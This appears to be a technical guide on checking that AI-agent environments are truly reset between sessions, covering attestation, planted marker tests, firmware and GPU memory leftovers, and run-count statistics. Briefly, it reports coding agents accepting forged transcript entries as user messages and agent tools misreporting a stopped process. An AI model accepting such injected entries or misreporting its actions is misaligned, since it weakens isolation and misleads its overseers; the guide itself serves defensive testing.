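- AWS's small virtual machines start from a snapshot made when the customer's image finishes building, and AWS states that the application resumes from that point. They run on Firecracker, AWS's lightweight hypervisor, which did not offer a TPM device when *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) examined it.
- On ordinary AWS machines, disk snapshots don't include the state of the virtual TPM, according to AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*. A new machine made from such a snapshot has to boot, so its measurements will be new.
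- If a QEMU machine uses the host's physical TPM, QEMU disables migration, the mechanism it also uses for saving and restoring machines, because a hardware TPM's state can't be moved.
- Deleting and recreating a container doesn't start a kernel at all. The host's boot registers stay the same however many containers come and go.

Linux also has a fast restart called kexec, in which the running kernel starts another one directly. This skips the hardware's normal start-up, so the TPM registers keep their old values and new measurements extend them. *IMA and EVM Concepts* explains that the verifier then needs the event logs from both kernels. Even with both logs, the replay can fail, because the saved log omits any measurements made between loading the new kernel and starting it. An operator who relies on attestation should use a full restart for resets.

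If a full boot after every session takes too long, the operator can boot the machine once, attest that boot, and save a snapshot before any agent uses the machine. The operator then hashes the snapshot's memory and disk files. At each reset, the host checks those hashes and records which files the hypervisor loaded. The host's records are then the evidence for the reset, since the quote covers only the boot that produced the snapshot.

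## Planting markers and looking for them after the reset

In a marker test, the operator plants something that the reset should remove, runs the reset and then looks for it. This works without a record of the environment's correct state, which manifests, hashes and attestation all require. The operator may have no such record for some layers, such as GPU memory or the firmware of a rented server.

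A marker is a harmless, unique item that serves only this purpose. Many people call it a canary, but the word has other meanings in computing:

- A canary release gives a new version of a program to a small share of users first, so that faults appear before everyone has it.
- A canary token is a decoy, such as a fake password, that alerts its owner when somebody uses it.
- A canary string is a fixed random text that benchmark authors put in their files so that AI developers can keep those files out of training data.
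- In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), canaries are random identifiers in web pages that help trace an AI agent to its owner.

A benchmark's canary string would make a bad marker because it never changes and belongs in the baseline, so an operator who found it after a reset couldn't tell whether the reset had worked.

### The procedure

1. The operator chooses the layers to test and generates a new random marker for each one. A list stored outside the environment records the layer, machine and session for every marker.
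2. A search confirms that none of the new markers is already present.
3. Once the agent's session has ended, a script plants the markers.
4. The same search runs again and has to find every marker.
5. The operator runs the reset and lets any pending work finish.
6. The search runs a third time. Any marker it finds has survived the reset.
7. The operator removes the survivors before the next session, since they are now residual state themselves.

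Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) used much the same method in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* to test whether prompts stay in memory after a language model on a personal computer has answered them. Each prompt contained a new identifier with 122 random bits. Even among a million identifiers, the chance that any two are the same is about 10⁻²⁵, so an exact match identifies the request it came from.

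Step 5 matters because a search can finish before a late write arrives. Casheekar and Tangirala ran a replay experiment that involved such writes. They also examined the public documents of ten agent-testing protocols, and for six of them found nothing about what happens to unfinished operations. An operator can test for late writes by having the script request a delayed write containing a marker, then searching again after the delay.

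For the coding agent in the Linux virtual machine, with its mounted volume, GPU and shared package cache, the markers could look like this:

| Layer | Marker | Expected result after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| System disk | A small file in the agent's home folder | Gone, along with the overlay |
| Processes | An idle program with the marker in its command line | Gone, because the shutdown ends it |
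| Boot settings | An unused variable in the virtual firmware | Gone only if the operator replaces the settings file |
| Mounted volume | A small file | Still there |
| GPU memory | A block filled with copies of the marker | Depends on the host |
| Shared package cache | An empty test package with the marker in its name | Still there |

Writing down the expected results before the test makes it more informative. If the operator expected the marker in the volume to survive and it disappears, they have misunderstood what the reset does, even though the result looks good.

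The operator should also plant a marker in the folder where the agent software saves its transcripts and check whether it is still there after the reset, because a leftover transcript could affect a later session that resumes from it. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When resuming a session, all three accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript as a message from the user.

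### Why the search has to find the marker first

If a search finds nothing after the reset, either the marker is gone or the search can't find markers of that kind. Step 4 rules out the second possibility, provided the operator uses the same search both times.

A search can find no marker even when the reset failed. Windows stores most registry text with two bytes per character, so searching the hive files for the one-byte version of a marker will miss it. A compressed or encrypted disk image won't contain the marker's bytes in readable form. Operating systems also hold new writes in memory for a while, so if the operator plants a file and cuts the power a second later, the marker may never reach the disk. Reading the marker back from inside the machine wouldn't reveal this, because the system would read it from memory. Before the reset, the operator should stop the machine and confirm from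 the host that the marker is on the disk.

A search can also make a successful reset look like a failed one. A search program that runs inside the machine has the marker in its own memory, and perhaps in the command history, where a later search could find it. Ibrahim and colleagues guarded against this by looking for markers from earlier requests as well as the latest one.

The result of a search for markers can depend heavily on where you look, as early experiments on solid-state drives show. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues filled drives with numbered 88-byte patterns, ran the drives' built-in erase command, then took the drives apart and read the memory chips directly. They had to bypass each drive's controller because it determines which physical copy of the data a computer can read. In a separate test with 1,000 small files, they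 found up to 16 old copies of some files on the chips.

Eight of the researchers' twelve drives reported supporting the erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the erasure had worked. Of the other seven, four erased reliably. Two worked only if somebody had recently reset the drive's firmware. Otherwise, they erased just the first block and reported the failure. The last drive reported success, but all its data was intact and a computer could still open its files normally.

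An operator who resets agent environments would care most about that last drive, because the next agent could read the files. The old copies on the chips are a smaller concern, since an agent that can only use the normal disk interface can't reach them. The search should cover at least everything a later agent could read. Searching beyond that is useful mainly when the next user of the hardware is a stranger.

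### Why the operator should plant the markers

A script that plants the markers and checks the machine directly avoids several problems with asking the agent to write them during its session, although asking the agent may seem more realistic. The agent can misunderstand the request, refuse it, write to a different folder or claim that a failed write succeeded. Even when the agent accurately relays what its tools report, those reports can be misleading. Li and colleagues found that a process can still be running after the agent's software reports that it has stopped the background task.

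An agent that knows about a marker may also treat it differently from ordinary leftovers, for example by deleting it while tidying up. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, identifiers placed in filenames worked 90% of the time when agents were unaware of them and 77% when agents were aware. Identifiers visible in the page worked 87% and 70% of the time, respectively. Tracing an agent is a different task from checking a reset, but the drop is a good reason to plant markers after the session ends.

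If the marker passes through the agent's conversation, the software may copy it to transcripts, logs and saved notes. An operator who finds a copy after the reset would then not know which layer it came from.

The script should still create markers the way the agent creates files, using the agent's account and permissions and the kinds of places where earlier sessions left files. If a cleanup deletes every file that belongs to the agent's account, a marker planted by an administrator would survive even though the agent's own files were gone. If the cleanup instead misses files in a hidden folder that agents use, a marker on the desktop would disappear and the operator would get a clean result.

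### The Cloudborne experiment

The best-known marker test of a reset produced the result mentioned earlier, in which a firmware change survived a server's handover between customers. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, published the experiment in February 2019. It used SoftLayer, IBM's cloud business, which rented each whole server to one customer at a time. IBM cleaned returned servers before offering them to other customers, and Eclypsium tested whether a change to a server's management controller would survive this process.

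The researchers picked a data centre that seemed to have few servers of one type, which improved their chances of getting the same one twice. They proceeded as follows:

1. They rented a server and confirmed that its management controller had the latest available firmware.
2. They recorded the serial numbers of the chassis and the product.
3. They made a copy of the controller's firmware in which a single bit was different. The bit was inside a comment in a configuration file, so the change had no effect on how the controller worked. They installed this version with an ordinary update tool.
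4. They added a user account with administrator access to the controller.
5. They released the server, and IBM's cleaning process began.
6. They rented more servers until one had the same chassis serial number.

The extra account was gone, but the flipped bit was still there. The controller had also kept its logs and its root password. A new customer could have learned from the logs what the previous one had done, and a previous customer who knew the password would have found it easier to regain control of the machine.

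Eclypsium planted both markers in the same small device, and IBM's process removed the account but missed the other marker. If Eclypsium had planted only the account, IBM's process would have passed the test. An operator therefore can't assume that a clean result for one part of a device applies to the rest.

The experiment depended on step 2, which is easy to overlook. Without the serial number, the researchers might have examined a different server, found no flipped bit and concluded that the cleaning had worked. The same mistake can happen with a pool of virtual machines. A missing marker is evidence that the reset worked only if the operator searches the disk, volume or physical host that held it.

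Checking the firmware's version number would not have helped either, because the altered copy was still the latest version. Eclypsium's John Loucaides told ITPro Today (*Bare-Metal Cloud Firmware Security Fail Isn't Limited to IBM*) that modified firmware can also misreport its version and whether a new installation succeeded. A marker test has the same weakness if it relies on the firmware under test to supply a copy of itself. Device attestation, where supported, would give the operator separate evidence.

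IBM responded the day before Eclypsium published. It began reinstalling the factory firmware on every management controller between customers, including those that already reported the latest version. It also erased the logs and generated new passwords. Barth reports in *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* that IBM classed the flaw as low severity. IBM argued that the controller's limited processing power and memory made attacks difficult, that each customer's controllers were on a private network, and that it had found no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw.

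Eclypsium disagreed and rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, which counts as critical. It argued that the controller's slow processor hardly matters, because the controller can read the server's files and memory, replace its operating system and send data over the network. The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* pointed out that Eclypsium had a commercial interest in the higher rating, since it sells firmware security products. But Eclypsium's argument about the controller's access is sound, and IBM's point about processing power is irrelevant to a retained log or password.

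The dispute was about how dangerous the flaw was. IBM acknowledged in its notice that altered firmware could pass to the next customer, which is what matters to an operator of agent environments. A single surviving marker is enough to prove that the cleaning process had a gap, but one server and one handover are too few to tell how common the problem was.

### Counting what survives a partial cleanup

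Marker tests can also show whether a repair to the reset has worked, but the result depends heavily on what the tester counts. Ibrahim and colleagues sent prompts from 12 simulated users, one after another, to a language-model server that stayed on throughout. They then searched its memory and found 110 copies of markers from 11 of the 12 users.

They traced the copies to ordinary processing. The server copied each prompt as it decoded the request, inserted the text into a template and enlarged its text buffers. When it had finished with a buffer, it released the memory without overwriting it. The researchers then changed the server to clear some of these structures and ran the test again:

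| | Original server | With partial clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Copies found | 110 | 78 |
| Amount of recovered text | 10.8 MB | 3.35 MB |
| Users with at least one surviving marker | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The repair removed 69% of the leftovers by volume but did not reduce the number of users whose prompts remained. The number of users is the right measure for a reset, because a later agent needs only one copy of an earlier agent's notes. Restarting the server between sessions would be simpler than finding every buffer, since the operating system clears a process's memory before giving it to another program.

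These markers were in memory that only another program on the same computer could have read. An agent that reaches the model server over a network has less access, so the result overstates what it could learn. But the researchers also found a flaw in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, that let one authenticated client load another client's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 trials and needed no access to the server's memory. An operator can search for markers both in the entire layer and through the interface that the next agent will have.

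### LatticeFlow's test of a managed agent

A customer who rents a hosted agent usually can't inspect the host's disks or memory, so the agent may have to help with the test. *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)*, from the AI evaluation company LatticeFlow, describes such a test for agents that run on Anthropic's platform. The test checks memory and files separately.

For the memory check, the evaluator generates a secret code and tells it to the agent in session A. In session B, the evaluator asks whether the agent knows the code. Another language model judges the reply, because an exact search would miss a paraphrase or an indirect reference.

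For the file check, the agent receives a unique string in session A and has to write it to a specified file. The evaluator confirms the write from the tool's result rather than from what the agent says. In session B, the agent has to read that file, and the evaluator searches the results of every tool call for the string. Each check scores 1 if nothing carried over and 0 if something did.

In LatticeFlow's example of a failure, the memory check scores 1 and the file check scores 0. The agent says it can't see earlier conversations, but its tool returns a string from an earlier conversation, so asking an agent whether it remembers anything is a poor substitute for checking the files.

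A pass is harder to interpret, because the scoring rule requires only that no tool call returns the string. An agent that refused to look, or looked in the wrong folder, would also pass. LatticeFlow's example of a pass is more convincing because the tool call targeted the right file and returned the error "No such file or directory". An operator could require that error for every pass, and could also have session B read another file that should exist, to show that the tool works.

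The memory check has no step equivalent to confirming the write. A model that habitually declines to repeat secrets will pass whether or not it remembers the code. One remedy is to ask for the code again within session A. Another is to run the test on an agent with its memory switched on and check that the agent fails, as it should.

Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* states that each session gets a fresh Linux container and that sessions do not share files. LatticeFlow's file check tests this with a single file in the temporary folder. Many rough cleanups empty that folder and little else, so adding a second file in the agent's home folder would make the test stronger. Developers can also attach memory stores and code repositories to a session, and each would need its own marker. Anthropic makes no such promise for agents that run on the customer's own computers, and LatticeFlow describes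 its test as the only behavioural evidence available in that case.

### What a run of clean resets shows

Suppose a marker in one layer survives each reset with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives in *n* resets is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher survival rate would have produced at least one survivor more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

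*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations. They gave it for *n* above 30.

| Clean resets | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
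| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If 300 resets are all clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is near 1%. At 30 seconds per reset, that test takes two and a half hours on one machine. An operator that runs 50 sessions a day could instead plant markers before its normal resets and reach 300 in six days.

Running LatticeFlow's test only once can still be worthwhile, despite the discouraging first row. If a layer lies outside the reset's scope, its marker will normally survive every reset, so one test will reveal it. Finding execution failures takes many repetitions, because a failure such as a script crashing when the disk is full may happen once in hundreds of resets.

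The bound covers only the layers with markers in them. Three hundred clean results for the system disk don't bound how often data survives in the package cache. Placing markers in five layers doesn't make 300 resets count as 1,500, because each layer was still tested only 300 times. If the search finds a surviving marker only 90% of the time, the bound rises to 3/(0.9 × 300), or about 1.1%.

The tested resets also have to resemble the ones the operator cares about. Two of the drives that Wei and colleagues examined erased properly only if their firmware had recently been reset. If a test script restarted the drive before each trial, all 300 trials could be clean while the same erase command failed in daily use. Planting markers after real sessions, on different days and machines, makes this kind of false result less likely.

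For the same reason, the rule doesn't apply to every result of zero. Casheekar and Tangirala recorded no carry-over in 200 pairs of runs with a verified reset, for which the rule would give an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%. But those runs repeated a fixed set of chosen delays on one test service, so the figure doesn't apply to resets elsewhere.

If a marker survives, the operator should find the cause, fix it and restart the count of clean resets from zero. One survivor in 300 resets puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.6%, but that bound applies only to the procedure before the fix. The count should also restart after any change to the golden image or the reset script that could affect the layer being tested.

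## Comparing how agents behave in reset and fresh environments

A marker test covers only the layers where the operator planted a marker. To avoid relying on a list of layers, the operator can run one group of sessions in reset environments and another, with the same tasks, in environments that no agent has used, then compare how the agents behave. After a full reset, the two groups should differ only by chance.

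### Software tests that depend on their order

The idea comes from software testing. Programmers check a program with automated tests, which should give the same results in any order. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, call a test order-dependent if its result changes with the order, for example if it passes before another test but fails after it. Usually one test has changed a variable, file or database record that the other relies on.

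A study of bug reports found 96 real cases in which a test's result depended on which other tests had run first. Running the tests in their usual order would not have revealed any of them. In 94 cases, a test failed although the program was fine. In the other two, the tests passed only because earlier tests had set a value that the program should have set itself, which hid a real bug in an Apache library for three years.

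*Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) explains the names that later researchers gave the tests involved. A "polluter" changes shared state and makes a "victim" fail, unless a "cleaner" runs between them and restores the state. A "brittle" test passes only if a "state setter" has run first. An agent's session can be a polluter if it breaks a configuration file, or a state setter if it leaves a solution behind, and the reset is supposed to be the cleaner.

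A suite of *n* tests has *n*! possible orders, far too many to try. Zhang and colleagues compared several shortcuts on 4,176 tests that programmers had written for four programs:

| Method | Dependent tests found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order once | 21 | 26 seconds |
| Run each test alone in a fresh process | 23 | 26 minutes |
| 10 random orders | 21 | 2 minutes |
| 100 random orders | 24 | 22 minutes |
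| 1,000 random orders | 29 | 3.8 hours |

These methods find only real dependences, but they can miss some. Four of the 29 tests changed their result only after a particular sequence of three tests.

Running each test alone is equivalent to giving each agent a fresh environment. Changing the order is useful when the operator can't create a fresh copy of some service, and reversing a list of tasks takes only one extra pass. The operator should also repeat the same task in the same environment, because an earlier attempt is most useful to an agent with the same task, as the git history was in Anthropic's tests.

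### How much leftovers changed success in SWE-Residual

*SWE-Residual* measured what happens when agents inherit another agent's failed attempt. Three predecessor agents worked on tasks from two benchmarks, DeepSWE (changes to a code repository) and Terminal-Bench (work on a whole machine). The experimenters kept attempts that the predecessor had declared complete but that failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Two people reviewed each one to confirm that it was a coherent attempt at the task.

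For DeepSWE, the experimenters rebuilt each state by applying the predecessor's changes to the original image without recording them in the git history. For Terminal-Bench, they replayed the predecessor's commands. They then checked that an agent could work in each rebuilt environment and that the hidden tests still ran and still failed. They dropped nine of the 207 candidates at this stage, leaving 198 states from 111 tasks.

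Five other agents then attempted the tasks from the clean and residual states. They had the same instructions and budgets in both conditions, and nobody told them about the earlier attempt.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, residual | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
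| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |

When agents started from residual states instead of clean ones, their success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench. Rankings also changed: on DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from clean states but trailed it by 15.2 from residual ones. A faulty reset could therefore lead an evaluator to choose the wrong agent.

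The agents usually noticed the earlier work but trusted it too much. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests and submitted after 43 steps without editing a file. Eleven hidden tests still failed, though the agent had passed all of them when it started from the clean state.

These results show how much damage leftover state can do, but not how often resets fail, because the experimenters left the state in place on purpose. They also chose attempts that looked finished but were wrong. If they had kept successful attempts instead, the next agent could have submitted the inherited answer, and scores would probably have risen.

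Leftovers can also help in less obvious ways. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports that research agents did better when they kept their workspace between tasks, especially on tight budgets. With more time, agents that started afresh partly caught up. An operator should therefore check whether agents do either better or worse in the reset environment than in a fresh one. A tight budget may make helpful leftovers easier to detect.

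### How many runs a comparison needs

Zhang and colleagues excluded tests with random results, but agents' results are always partly random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick the most likely next word, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then used slightly different searches, and only one solved the task.

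A comparison based on only a few runs is unreliable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of coding agents and models and found that the weaker combination came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws of three runs each. It recommends basing the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

Suppose that difference is 5 points and the agent succeeds about half the time. The outcome of one run then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of runs per arm, meaning in each of the two groups:

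*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference (its power). As a check, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a reference table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 389 runs per group for comparing 40% with 50%. Halving that difference requires about four times as many runs, or about 1,556 per group.

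Occasional failures are particularly hard to detect because the successful resets dilute their effect. Suppose each failed reset lowers the next agent's chance of success by 50 points, which is near the largest drops in *SWE-Residual*:

| Share of resets that fail | Average difference | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 points | 98 |
| 20% | 10 points | 392 |
| 10% | 5 points | 1,568 |
| 2% | 1 point | 39,200 |

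If one reset in ten fails to clear a layer that contains a marker, searching that layer after each of 29 resets gives a 95% chance of finding the marker at least once. Comparing behaviour takes far more resources and makes sense mainly for layers that the operator can't search or hasn't thought of.

Running every task in both environments reduces the number of runs needed. In one of Miller's examples, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and differences between tasks account for a third of the variance. Comparing each task's results across the two environments removes that third. If the reset affects all tasks equally, about 1,050 runs in each environment are then enough, for instance 105 tasks run ten times each. The operator should average each task's runs before comparing, because ten runs of one task are less informative than one run of each of ten tasks. Consecutive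 sessions in the same environment also need to be grouped, since one failed reset can affect all of them.

### CUA-Sandbox's higher scores

Yan and colleagues compared CUA-Sandbox with ordinary Docker environments, using four models and three benchmarks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the model Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 24.40% under Docker and 34.39% under CUA-Sandbox. The researchers interpret their results as evidence that CUA-Sandbox preserves task performance. That is a fair reading if the concern is that agents might do worse, but a ten-point gain is as much evidence against the two environments being equivalent as a ten-point loss would be.

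More than half of the gap comes from one category, professional software. The OSWorld score gives five categories equal weight, regardless of how many tasks each contains. Muse-Glimmer-30B rose from 24.49% to 53.06% in professional software, which adds 28.57 / 5 = 5.7 points to the average. Those percentages match 12 and 26 successes out of 49 tasks, so 14 extra successes would account for most of the gap. The other four categories rose by 3.6 to 7.1 points.

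Chance may have enlarged this gap, but it is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. CUA-Sandbox scored higher in all twelve pairings of a model with a benchmark, although the other eleven gaps were only 0.4 to 3.5 points. If neither system had an advantage and the pairings were independent, the same system would score higher in all twelve only about once in 2,000 times.

The pattern is good evidence that the two systems differ in some way that affects agents, but it is not evidence of residual state. Yan and colleagues count unresolved environment, browser and evaluator errors as failures, so a less reliable system would score lower even if every session started from the correct state. Testing CUA-Sandbox's reset would require comparing reset and newly created environments within CUA-Sandbox.

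### Differences that have nothing to do with leftovers

Differences in computing resources alone can produce a gap as large as the one the operator is looking for. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and the loosest had no limit. Without a limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting, and infrastructure errors caused 0.5% of tasks to fail instead of 5.8%.

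Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Removing a limit of three times the recommended resources cut errors by 1.6 percentage points but raised success by almost 4, because agents could use approaches that needed more memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where five times the memory raised success by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success seemed to vary with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally.

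If the fresh environments run on new, idle machines and the reset ones on busy machines, the operator may mistake the effect of machine load for residual state. Randomly assigning sessions to the two groups, and running both groups on the same kind of machine during the same hours, prevents most such mistakes. But if a process from an earlier session is still using memory, the memory shortage is a result of the failed reset, and the operator shouldn't correct for it.

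Two further comparisons help show whether the test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that used a null test, comparing two samples of the same model, and controls with a known effect. For a reset, the null test would compare two groups of fresh environments, and a difference larger than chance would point to a fault in the set-up. For the control, the operator could deliberately leave an earlier solution in place and confirm that the scores change.

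The same method also sets the equivalence limits in advance. This matters because a test with few runs will usually find no significant difference, whether or not the reset works. With 1,570 runs per arm and identical scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.5 points. An operator who had decided beforehand to tolerate differences of up to 5 points could accept that result. If the observed difference were 2 points, the interval would reach 5.5, past the limit, and the result would be inconclusive.

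### What the comparison misses

The test can't reveal state that the agents don't use while it runs. Suppose an earlier session left a password for a database. If none of the test tasks involves the database, the scores will match, but a later agent with a different task could still find the password and use it.

The comparison also misses anything that both groups share. An old solution in the golden image would help agents in fresh and reset environments equally. Changes left on a web server that all the machines use would also affect both groups. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) notes that two web benchmarks require the operator to restore the server before testing the next agent, since the previous one may have changed a user's profile. Without that step, a new browser connected to the server would not be a fresh environment.

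The phones used by Beechey and colleagues get a full reset only periodically. An operator could stop training the agent and compare its success just after a full reset with its success many sessions later. A difference could reveal the effect of leftover files, but the comparison could miss the effect of social media posts, which would survive the full reset and could affect both sets of sessions.

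If leftovers from earlier sessions help agents with some tasks and mislead them on others, the effects can cancel out in the average. Comparing tasks individually can reveal this but produces more false alarms. With 100 tasks and a 5% false-alarm rate, about five will seem to differ by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes standard corrections for these false alarms.

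Even a clear difference in behavior doesn't show which layer caused it. Reading the agents' transcripts is the easiest first check, because a command that opens a file missing from the baseline manifest points directly to a leftover. If the transcripts don't help, the operator can replace one component at a time, such as the mounted volume, and repeat the comparison. That could take thousands more runs, so inspecting the suspected layer with a manifest or a marker is usually more practical.

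## Checking state outside the disk image

Even a perfect restore of the system disk doesn't reset the GPU's memory, the mounted volume or the shared package cache, so the coding agent in the Linux virtual machine could leave something in all three. An agent with wider access could also add database records, create an access token that still works after the session, or post on a public site. Changes to management-controller firmware, the layer in the Cloudborne experiment, could also survive the restore.

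Many of these layers have a command that clears them and reports success or failure. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014), in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, object that the user has to trust this report and can't easily check it. One of the solid-state drives that Wei and colleagues tested reported a successful erase while all its data remained intact. The operator therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the command itself.

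### Leftovers in GPU memory

A GPU has a large main memory that all its processing units share. Each unit also has its own small, fast local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB. Shutting down a virtual machine ends its programs but doesn't cut power to the host's GPU, so data can stay in the GPU's memory until something overwrites it.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, showed that on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read what another had left in local memory, even if the other belonged to a different user or container. Their marker test used two small GPU programs. One, the writer, filled local memory with a known value. The other, the listener, then copied out local memory without writing to it first. If the known value appeared in the copy, the GPU hadn't cleared its local memory between the two programs.

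On one AMD graphics card, the listener could recover the card's entire local memory each time it ran, about 5.5 MB (84 units of 64 KB each). While a 7-billion-parameter language model answered a single query, the listener could recover a total of 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision.

The researchers didn't observe the leak on NVIDIA devices, and CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, also records this. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their GPUs were unaffected. Earlier academic work had found leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, including between virtual machines, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that NVIDIA may have learned from that work.

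The fixes differ by manufacturer. Apple confirmed that its A17 and M3 processors contain a fix, but an M2 laptop still leaked in January 2024. Qualcomm and Imagination released updates around the same time, though Qualcomm's covered only some devices. According to AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, drivers released since May 2024 offer a mode that stops programs from using the GPU at the same time and clears registers between programs. The mode is off by default because it slows some workloads, so an administrator has to turn it on. For several older graphics cards, the bulletin still gave a target date of October 2025.

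An up-to-date driver is therefore no evidence that an AMD GPU clears its memory. The operator has to check the setting and then run a marker test. AMD's description of the mode mentions registers but not local memory, which is another reason to test.

For checking a reset, a random marker is better than the number 123 used in the published test, which could turn up by chance. The listener program can also fail silently, because the GPU compiler may remove a read that seems unnecessary. Sorensen and Khlaaf prevented this by trial and error. As in any marker test, the operator should first check that the search works, in this case by having the listener write a marker and then search for it.

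Main memory needs a separate test because it is thousands of times larger and the driver manages it differently. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines how NVIDIA's driver clears this memory in confidential-computing mode, which is meant to protect data from the host. When the driver frees memory, it sends overwrite commands to a security processor on the GPU. It splits a large area into smaller pieces and signs the commands for each. The researchers found keys that protect data sent to this processor but none for data it sends back. So a signed command is good evidence that the driver requested the overwrite, but it doesn't show that the processor carried it out.

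### Proofs of secure erasure

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a way to check that a device has erased its memory without knowing what was in it. A verifier fills the memory with random data and asks a question that the device can answer only if it has kept all of that data. The protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier generates *n* random bits, where *n* is the size of the device's whole writable memory, and sends them to the device.
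2. The device stores them, overwriting everything it held before.
3. The device takes the last *k* bits (at least 128) as a key and computes a keyed checksum of all the others. It sends the result to the verifier.
4. The verifier has the same bits, so it computes the same checksum and compares the two.

The key has to arrive after the data. With an ordinary hash, a dishonest device could process each piece of data as it arrived and then discard it, leaving the old contents in place. The device can't start a keyed checksum without the key, so it has to store all the data until the key arrives. It can't compress the data to save space, because the data is random.

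Suppose the device secretly keeps *b* bits of its old contents. It then has room for only *n* − *b* of the *n* random bits and has to guess the rest, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵇ. If it keeps one byte, it has a 1 in 256 chance of passing. For a ten-character note, which takes up 80 bits, the chance is about 10⁻²⁴. (A device could also guess the checksum itself, but a 128-bit checksum makes this even less likely.)

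This reasoning depends on four assumptions about the device:

- The verifier knows how much memory it has.
- Nobody has modified its hardware.
- It has a small read-only memory with the code for the protocol, which an intruder can't change.
- It gets no outside help while the protocol runs.

The code also needs some working memory, which the random data can't fill while the code is using it. This leaves a gap of 260 to 274 bytes in the versions that use a checksum, which is enough to hold a password. Perito and Tsudik suggest keeping this area as small as possible or including it in the checksum.

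Sending the data was slow on the wireless sensors they used. Filling 644 KB took about 59 seconds at 11,000 bytes per second, and the fastest checksum took another 28 seconds. Many data-centre GPUs have 80 GB of memory, for which the transfer alone would take:

| Connection | Speed | Time for 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor's radio | 11,000 bytes per second | 84 days |
| 1 Gbit/s network | 125 MB per second | 10 minutes 40 seconds |
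| 10 Gbit/s network | 1.25 GB per second | 64 seconds |
| Direct link from the host | 25 GB per second | 3.2 seconds |

A delay of a few seconds between sessions is acceptable, and even a minute might be. To save time, Perito and Tsudik also consider computing the checksum over a random tenth of the blocks. A note that fits into one block would then go undetected nine times out of ten, as it would with a sampled disk image.

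### Why a GPU is a difficult case

On a GPU, the hardest assumption to meet is that the device gets no outside help. The host computer usually has plenty of memory, so it could store the random data and compute the checksum while the GPU's memory stayed unchanged. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that outsourcing the calculation trivially defeats the usual protocols.

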